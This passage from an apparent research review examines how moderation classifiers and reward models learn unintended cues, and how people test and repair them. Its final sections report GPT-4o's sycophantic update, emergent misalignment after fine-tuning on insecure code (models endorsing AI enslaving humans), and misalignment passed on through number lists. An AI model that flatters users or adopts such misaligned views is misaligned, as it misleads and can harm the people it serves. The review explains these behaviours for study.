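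The 18 models also made different kinds of errors. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 flagged far too much, while WildGuard and several versions of Llama Guard missed more texts than they wrongly flagged. Since WildGuard does not flag everything, its behaviour on the reclaimed slurs probably came from the slurs themselves, or from texts unlike those its makers had in mind.

### When training labels outweigh the written rule

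LR-Guard also provides unusually direct evidence on whether a guard model follows its written rule. Its prompt defines an unsafe request as one that asks for or encourages "harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions". Islam and colleagues trained three versions from the same language model with the same instruction, each on a different dataset. They then tested all three on the prompts of one dataset, AEGIS2.0:

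| Version trained on | Safe prompts wrongly flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% | 6.0% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% | 27.8% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix wrongly flagged only 6.1% of the safe prompts in its own test set. The datasets probably use different standards for what counts as unsafe, so some of its 40.1% false-flag rate may reflect disagreements rather than mistakes. But if a model decided by the written rule alone, changing its training data would not change its answers. When the rule is short and vague, many of the model's decisions depend on how the training examples were labeled.

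Those labels can bring back the patterns that a written policy was supposed to avoid. To train a guard model called SafePhi, Machlovi and colleagues combined ten datasets and labeled every example "safe" or "unsafe". One of the ten consists of 36,050 Reddit comments containing slurs, 98.2% of which were labeled unsafe. The comments labeled unsafe include some that the original dataset classed as non-derogatory and others in which the word has a second, innocent meaning. A model trained on such data is likely to learn to treat the word itself as the violation.

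SafePhi's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.89 on a held-out part of the combined data, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Some of that lead may come from SafePhi having learned the dataset's own labels, including the doubtful ones.

### Resistance to new shortcuts

A language model that has not been trained for the task cannot pick up shortcuts from the task's training data, which is a clear advantage. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested misinformation detectors after adding shortcuts to the data. A language model rewrote news and claims so that, for example, false items were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive in the training data, with the pairing reversed in the test data. Two language models, Mistral and Llama 3, worked from a prompt alone. BERT and DeBERTa, which are older and smaller language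 models, supplied the text features for classifiers trained on the rewritten data.

| Accuracy, average of 16 datasets | No added shortcut | Sentiment | Tone | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| BERT, trained | 78.1% | 9.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |

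The trained detectors did far worse than guessing because they had learned the shortcut, which now predicted the wrong label. After training on the data with altered sentiment, DeBERTa even classified sentiment better in other datasets.

The prompted models' accuracy barely changed, so they were not relying much on sentiment, tone or simple words to decide what was true. However, they weren't very accurate to begin with. A coin toss would also be unaffected by shortcuts, but it would be only about 50% accurate on evenly divided data. The trained detectors were much more accurate on data without an added shortcut, and a platform would have to weigh that advantage against the risk that their accuracy would collapse.

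A prompted model can also bring a shortcut with it. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked language models whether notes about hospital patients recorded current or past drug use. They counted how often a model reported drug use when the note recorded none. These are the rates for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters:

| What the prompt contained | Notes recording alcohol use | Other notes |
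|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% |
| Three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% |
| A warning not to infer one habit from another | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 33.8% | 6.8% |

The model made far more false findings in notes that recorded drinking, although nobody had trained it on the task. When Sakib and colleagues removed the mentions of alcohol, the rate of false findings in these notes fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. The mentions therefore caused some of the errors, but most of the gap between these notes and the others remained. When the model was given only instructions, the rate in notes recording alcohol use was also higher for men (71.2%) than for women (53.7%).

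Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the false findings in notes that recorded drinking. The fairer comparison may be with the 48.3% that the model reached with three examples, because the step-by-step prompt also told it to consider the examples provided. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall but did not remove the false association. Errors fell by a larger proportion in the other notes, so a note that recorded drinking went from being 2.3 times as likely as another to produce a false finding to being five times as likely.

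Written reasoning is also slow, which matters to a platform that handles millions of posts a day. ARBITER, the guard model that writes out its reasoning, took 9.8 seconds per prompt when Islam and colleagues ran it one prompt at a time. LR-Guard, which they trained to skip the written steps, took half a second and made about as many errors on XSTest.

For the hospital notes, training on suitable labels worked about as well as reasoning. A much smaller version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, initially produced false findings in 73.1% of the notes recording alcohol use. After Sakib and colleagues trained it on labelled notes, the rate fell to 32.4%, slightly below the larger model's rate with reasoning.

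## How unintended patterns are found and removed

Sakib and colleagues could measure false findings of drug use because they already suspected that mentions of alcohol might cause them. The owner of a faulty classifier often has no such suspicion, and must find out which cues predict the label in the data, which of those cues the model relies on, and whether removing that reliance improves the model's decisions. A cue can strongly predict the label in the data without affecting the model, and a repair can reduce the model's reliance on a cue without improving moderation.

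Counting is enough to find cues in the data. Wiegand and colleagues ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with abuse. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, also looked for grammatical patterns. Their example is "The wall is", a neutral phrase that can become a sign of hate on a site where people argue about the US border wall. Identity words were tied to hate in almost all of their nine datasets, but the grammatical patterns differed between datasets.

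Error rates by group are evidence about a model, but they don't identify the cue it responds to. A classifier may do badly on comments about Muslims because it reacts to the word "Muslim", or because those comments contain more irony or quoted abuse. Separating these explanations requires controlling the text the model reads.

### HateCheck

Software engineers often test a program one ability at a time, using inputs for which they know the right output. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of such tests for English hate speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, which gave them 59 abilities to consider. They kept 29, partly by dropping any for which people disagreed about the right answer, such as recognising hateful jokes.

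Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Most cases come from templates filled with the names of seven groups, so every group appears in the same sentences. Five annotators checked each case, and the researchers removed the doubtful ones, leaving 3,728.

Around the end of 2020, they tested Perspective, SiftNinja (a commercial service), and two versions of the language model BERT. They had trained the BERT models to find hateful tweets in the two datasets that Sap and colleagues used to study dialect.

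| Share classified correctly | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
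| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

The two BERT models had almost the same F1 score on held-out tweets (70.8 and 70.3), but one handled neutral mentions of groups far better. The model trained on the smaller dataset got only 35% of the cases about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other six groups. Since both models have the same design, the training data probably explains most of these differences.

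SiftNinja's perfect result on neutral mentions means little because the system flagged hardly anything. A test of harmless texts therefore needs a matching test of hateful ones.

A failed test doesn't always show which cue the model relied on. A model that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" may be reacting to "Muslim" or to "die", or may be bad at handling negation. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test only rules out one weakness. Their test cases average nine words and include no surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

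### From a proposed pattern to a tested one

HateCheck covers only weaknesses that somebody thought of. *UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published in August 2026, uses a language model to propose patterns and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. They ran it on a version of Civil Comments with about 269,000 training comments and labels for eight identities.

First, GPT-4o read 5,000 comments in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that recurred in them. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any comment, such as a check for the words "idiot" and "stupid". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote any code that did not. This check and merging near-duplicates reduced the 1,695 proposals to 223.

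The next step is statistical. If a rule is true for *a* toxic and *b* harmless comments, and false for *c* toxic and *d* harmless ones, then

odds ratio = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*)

Each rule needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and had to pass a significance test corrected for the number of rules tried. It then had to pass again on comments that had been set aside. The researchers grouped the remaining rules that tended to occur together and kept the ten best.

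Up to this point, the procedure describes only the data. To test a trained model, the researchers first looked at harmless comments for which a rule was true, and checked whether the model called them toxic unusually often. GPT-4o then rewrote comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label the same. The code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and Qwen3-32B had to judge the label independently. For each accepted pair, the effect is

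Δ*p* = *p*(toxic | edited comment) − *p*(toxic | original comment)

A rule counted as a cue the model used if removing the pattern lowered the model's probability by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. A person read 100 accepted edits, half of them from a different task, and found that 94 kept the label and 98 no longer contained the pattern.

All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough initial training. Six contained identity words, which covered all eight labelled identities except men and women. The other four detected talk of racism and sexism, frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults. Removing the names of ethnic and religious groups lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 52 points, and removing insults lowered it by 67.

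These numbers probably overstate the effect of each cue, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns it could from a comment at once. A comment that contained both a group's name and "idiot" could lose both. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer passed the test for BERT.

Insults are also an odd example of a spurious cue for toxicity, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The edits do show that BERT relies heavily on particular insulting words, even when the rest of the comment is still toxic. This may cause it to miss abuse that uses unfamiliar words, but a platform would not want its classifier to ignore insults.

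### Correlated but not in use

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, where they expected to find no spurious cues. Words such as "terrible" and "brilliant" predict whether a review is negative or positive because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. The statistical step selected ten rules in each of two datasets, all based on such words. Thirteen of the 20 rules had enough examples for the editing test, and none of those counted as a cue the classifier was using. The average change in probability was less than one percentage point in both datasets.

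This is evidence that the test doesn't always find a dependence, though it comes from one model and one training run. BERT may still use the word "terrible" when it appears. An edited review had to stay negative, so it must have expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT could use those instead. When the researchers retrained the model to rely less on the rejected rules anyway, its accuracy on one of the datasets fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%.

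In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the strongest correlation involved pairs whose first sentence contained a word such as "always" or "every" and whose second contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high for these pairs as for others. Removing the pattern had no statistically significant effect on BERT or RoBERTa, so the test did not show that either model used it. However, the test had only 27 edited pairs for this pattern and could easily have missed a modest effect. Three other patterns affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data.

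### Minimising the worst group's loss

Once engineers know which cue a model uses, they can change the data, as Dixon and colleagues did by adding harmless comments, or change the training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write this as an average over groups, where a group is a combination of label and cue:

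average loss = Σ *P*(*g*) × *L*(*g*), summed over all groups *g*

Here *P*(*g*) is the group's share of the data and *L*(*g*) is the average loss on its examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces this with

worst-group loss = the largest *L*(*g*) of any group

With invented numbers for two models and 1,000 comments, the two objectives disagree:

| Group | Comments | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
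|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no identity word | 850 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Harmless, identity word | 20 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Abusive, no identity word | 50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Abusive, identity word | 80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average loss | | 0.097 | 0.131 |
| Worst-group loss | | 1.50 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training prefers model A, because the 20 harmless comments that it gets badly wrong hardly affect the average. Group DRO prefers model B.

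Large networks can defeat this objective by memorising the training data, which can also cancel the benefit of giving small groups extra weight. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO therefore needs either a strong penalty on large parameter values or early stopping. With either one, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

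Group DRO is also slow. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand. It usually corrected models better than the quicker method described next, but in some cases it lowered accuracy on the larger groups.

### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on an unintended cue has often learned the true feature as well but given it too little weight. Retraining the whole network may then be unnecessary. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer.

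Let *h*(*x*) be the list of numbers that the fixed part of the network computes from a comment *x*. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights *w*, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability. Engineers assemble a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group and choose new values for *w* and the constant that minimise

average loss on the balanced examples + *λ* × (sum of the squared weights)

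The second term penalizes large weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The cue no longer predicts the label in the balanced data, so giving it weight in the new last layer would do little to reduce prediction error.

*UNMASK* uses each tested rule to divide the training comments into four groups, by whether the comment fits the rule and whether it is toxic. The researchers draw the same number of comments from each group, combine the samples for all the rules, and retrain the model's last layer on them.

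This repair works only if *h*(*x*) contains the right information in a form that one layer can use. On the sentence-pair task, it lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 62% to 38%, perhaps because the shortcuts there involve word patterns spread across three labels.

### Penalising reliance on identity words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, took a more direct approach. They estimated how much a word contributes to a model's decision and added that contribution to the loss. To estimate it, they masked the word, measured how far the hate score fell, and averaged the result over different neighbouring words that a language model had filled in. If *φ*(*w*) is this contribution, the new objective is

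total loss = ordinary loss + *α* × Σ *φ*(*w*)², summed over the identity words in the text

A larger *α* penalizes reliance on the words more heavily. Varying the words around a given word is meant to isolate that word's own contribution, so the model can still learn that "black" is hateful in some contexts and harmless in others.

The researchers trained BERT on posts from the social network Gab, with penalties on 25 identity words. They also tried deleting those words from every text. To measure how often text was wrongly flagged as hateful, they used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the words and that they assumed were not hateful.

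| Version of the model | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | News articles correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 66.8% | 77.8% |
| Identity words deleted | 67.6% | 60.1% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty (*α* = 0.1) | 70.2% | 69.0% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (*α* = 1) | 64.3% | 69.4% | 90.1% |

Deleting the words more than halved the wrong flags on news articles, but the model then missed more hate speech. The strong penalty reduced those wrong flags just as much without lowering recall, though more of the model's flags on Gab were wrong. Recall under ordinary training varied by about seven points between runs, so the small increases in recall with the penalty may be due to chance.

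Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with partial success. On Gab, the weak penalty raised the share of news articles correctly passed from 70.5% to 74.6%, well below the 84.4% they got by deleting the words. On data from the forum Stormfront, the share fell slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%. The penalty is a plausible fix, but its benefit seems to depend on the dataset and the details of training.

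### Results on Civil Comments

Researchers usually compare repairs on Civil Comments by worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each of the eight identities. Most of the figures below are averages of three training runs done for *UNMASK*. The figure for groups labelled by hand is one Kirichenko and colleagues had already published.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
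| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups labelled by hand | 70.1% | Not tested |
| Last layer retrained, groups from *UNMASK* | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Group DRO | Not tested | Not tested |
| Penalty on identity words | Not tested | Not tested |

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which combines a worst-group objective with a penalty on the part of *h*(*x*) that carries the cue. Product of experts trains a small model on the cues alone and combines it with the main model during training, so the main model gains little by learning the same cues. LEACE removes the cues from *h*(*x*) mathematically.

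The groups built from automatically discovered rules did about as well as those labelled by hand. The difference between 71.8% and 70.1% does not show that the automatic groups are better, because the BERT result varied by about two points between runs and the two figures come from separate experiments.

The table has no figure for group DRO because the comparison did not include it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses group DRO and deep feature reweighting as standard baselines. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports another experiment on Civil Comments, which kept the features fixed and trained only the classifier on top of them. A method that builds on group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by about six points. Ordinary training therefore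 classified at most about half of its worst group correctly, so the setting is too different for the table. Some researchers also score Civil Comments with four groups instead of 16, so their figures can't be compared with these.

### What the worst group measures

With ordinary training, the model did worst, of the 16 groups, on toxic comments that mention Christians. Its 59% accuracy there means that it missed 41% of those comments. The rise from 59% to 72% is therefore not good evidence that harmless comments about minorities became much less likely to be removed.

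Most comments in the dataset are harmless, but half of the balanced examples are toxic, so retraining on the balanced examples makes a model more likely to call any comment toxic. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, probably because it wrongly flagged more harmless comments. Lowering the threshold for flagging a comment, without retraining, might achieve part of the same improvement.

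A further experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava supports this reading. They built groups from the ten words most closely tied to toxicity, all of which were insults rather than identity words. Retraining the last layer on those groups raised worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, nearly half of the full improvement, though the result varied by about seven points between runs. At least some of the gain in the table may therefore have nothing to do with identity words.

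### Groups that nobody named

Group DRO and deep feature reweighting protect only the groups they are given. The eight identities labelled in Civil Comments include Muslims, Black people and LGBTQ people, but not disabled people or immigrants. One of the BERT models in *HateCheck* did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37% of them right. A model could fail in this way and still have high worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments.

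Engineers can instead guess the groups from a model's mistakes. One method, called Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. On Civil Comments, BERT got only about 3% of examples wrong, which was too few for the method to work, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. The method is also unreliable when the labels are wrong. If a harmless post in an unfamiliar dialect is labelled toxic, a model that correctly passes it will be counted as mistaken, so the data has to be relabelled first.

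Rules written as code extend the search to cues that nobody listed. A line of code can count words or compare lengths, but it cannot easily recognise a topic, a sarcastic tone or a style of writing, so *UNMASK* will miss any shortcut based on these.

### When another cue takes over

A model that loses one cue may come to rely on another. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their contribution to BERT's hate score on Gab before and after adding the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, and words clearly connected to hateful rhetoric, such as "traitor" and "infection", rose into the top 20. So did "stayed", "alive" and "ought". The researchers take the new ranking as a sign that the model learned from context, but that explanation fits "traitor" and "infection" better than the other three words. "Stayed" rose by 5,606 places, though there is no obvious reason why it should indicate hate.

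Repairs can also leave much of the original dependence in place. In a check on BERT, retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of removing the tested cues by 62%, leaving 38% of it. Repeating the search for cues after a repair would reveal both problems, at least for cues that the search can describe.

### Cues that carry real information

In Civil Comments, a mention of identity multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 1.5. Suppose the rest of a comment suggests a 45% chance that it is toxic, and that the mention is independent evidence. The mention then raises the odds from 0.82 to 1.23, or a probability of 55%. At a threshold of 50%, a model flags the comment only if it uses the mention. Over many such comments, a model that ignores the mention will miss more abuse but wrongly flag fewer harmless comments.

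The results for product of experts show this trade-off. The researchers compared versions that used the rules from *UNMASK* with versions that used simpler lists of cues. With the *UNMASK* rules, the model was more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains on comments mentioning Black and LGBTQ people. It was less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over the 16 groups, the versions' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points.

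The best of the simpler lists had higher worst-group accuracy, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%, because the worst groups consisted of toxic comments. A platform that removes flagged comments automatically might still prefer the version with the lower score, since that version wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about minorities. If moderators read every flagged comment before acting on it, a wrong flag does less damage, and the version that catches more abuse may be better.

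## The same problem in reward models and chatbots

Chatbot developers use a reward model, which is similar to a moderation classifier, to train chatbots. It learns from people's choices between answers, so it can pick up unintended cues in the same way as a toxicity classifier. The consequences differ because a moderation classifier scores text that somebody has already written, while training pushes the chatbot to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

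### From preference pairs to a trained chatbot

Each training example for a reward model contains a prompt and two answers, one of which a rater preferred. The reward model gives the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the usual assumption is that

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters choose the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when flattery adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to an answer's score.

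Next comes reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength *β* keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the best solution under this penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(*r*/*β*)

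If *β* is 0.1, the bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the flattering version by about 58. A chatbot that chose it 10% of the time would then choose it about 86% of the time, compared with 14% if *β* were 1. When *β* is small, a slight preference for flattery among the raters can therefore become the chatbot's normal behaviour, whereas a classifier with the same preference would misjudge some posts but not produce more of them.

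This can happen without further training of the chatbot. In best-of-*N* selection, the chatbot writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If 5% of its answers contain a quirk that raises the reward model's score, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 answers will contain it.

### Length and confidence

Length is one of the best-documented cues. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question, a language model supplied a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded.

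None of the five models did. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at normal length, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded. Several newer models instead marked long answers down. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding the same words to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

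Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, then tried a penalty on length while training a small chatbot:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Open-ended factual questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers argue that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already score badly, and so made the chatbot more confident and less accurate. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from shorter answers leaving things out. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty, intended as a fix, caused both changes. This result also shows that training against a reward model doesn't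 always amplify every cue that reward models are known to favour.

The researchers also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem to another cue, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In the proof, the reward model and the test answers stay the same, and only the chatbot's starting point varies. The test results are then identical, but the trained chatbots behave differently. Testers therefore have to examine what the chatbot writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published studies of such repairs, and none had reported enough to show that a repair had worked.

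### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth. To test for it, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer from the user to the prompt.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
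| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The AllenAI model gives the clearest evidence of sycophancy, because it almost always accepted a right suggestion and accepted a wrong one more than half the time. DeBERTa had answered all of these questions correctly without help, but did so only 60% of the time when the user suggested the right answer. Any suggestion seems to have confused it, so its 63% is weak evidence of a preference for agreement.

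The researchers reduced the biases related to length and expressions of doubt by finding a direction in the network's internal numbers that tracked each cue and subtracting it. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This makes sense, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer.

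*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) can increase such agreement. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) stresses that whether agreement rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparisons. If raters preferred candid answers 60% of the time, flattery would become rarer under the formula above.

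### Dialect

Toxicity classifiers learned to penalise African American English partly from their raters, and reward models also depend on raters' judgments. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They translated the prompts and answers from mainstream English into African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

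Every model was less accurate at picking the better answer after translation. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model favoured the answer that supplied the PIN "1234".

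All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, even when the prompt was in the dialect. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. But speakers rated text translated with some of these rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the lower scores may partly reflect awkward writing. When the researchers used 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, nine models scored the dialect significantly higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which is unfamiliar input for a reward model. The evidence is therefore stronger for the drop in accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect.

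Yang (2026) also found an inconsistent pattern in *The Dialect Tax*, which gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer for both versions. Eight models' scores differed significantly by dialect, but the differences were small and changed direction with the task. On average, the models favoured standard English for problems about algorithms and African American English for logic and planning. Single words scored without context got higher scores if they appeared only in the African American English texts than if they appeared only in the standard English ones. Yang's study does not directly replicate that of Mire and colleagues, because Yang changed only the dialect of the question, while they also changed that of the answer.

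Chatbots show a related tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) split tweets in the dialect into a beginning and a continuation, then compared the probabilities that six chat models gave to the real continuation and to a standard English version of it. All six gave the standard version a higher probability. When asked to choose between the two, however, one model mostly chose the dialect and another chose each about half the time. A language model had written the standard versions, which may have made them easier for other language models to predict. The experiment also can't show whether the tendency came from reward models or from earlier training on general text.

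Refusals follow another pattern, similar to the trouble with identity words in moderation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) analyzed more than 24,000 responses from two chat models. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American English or Singaporean English. The researchers see this as a sign that safety-trained models react to explicit identity words. But they used only one instruction for each dialect (one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), so the models may have responded to the casual tone of the wording.

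### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot learning the wrong thing from approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

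The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid one on the main signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to encourage flattery.

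OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

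Before release, OpenAI had tested the model on fixed sets of questions and with a small number of users. The results were mostly good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

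The user trial could not have been an independent check, because one of its measures was the same kind of thumbs-up rating that the update had added to training. If people rate flattery highly, their ratings reward it in training and then make the resulting model look like an improvement in the trial. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

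OpenAI's account is unusually detailed, but it contains no measurements of sycophancy and no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. The company calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment. The account is good evidence that OpenAI's tests missed the behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much the user ratings contributed to it.

### Insecure code and misaligned answers

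Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, can also change how the model behaves in situations the examples don't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and about 6% on a broader set. In some answers, the model said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o hardly ever gave such answers.

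In a comparison version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on that version showed almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone did not cause the change. The change depended on the assistant in the examples appearing to deceive the user.

The effect was weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tried. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning open models on other harmful material, such as bad medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, offered an explanation. The fine-tuning had strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored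 normal behaviour.

### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked that copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the numbers came from a misaligned model, and the copy trained on them also began to give misaligned answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

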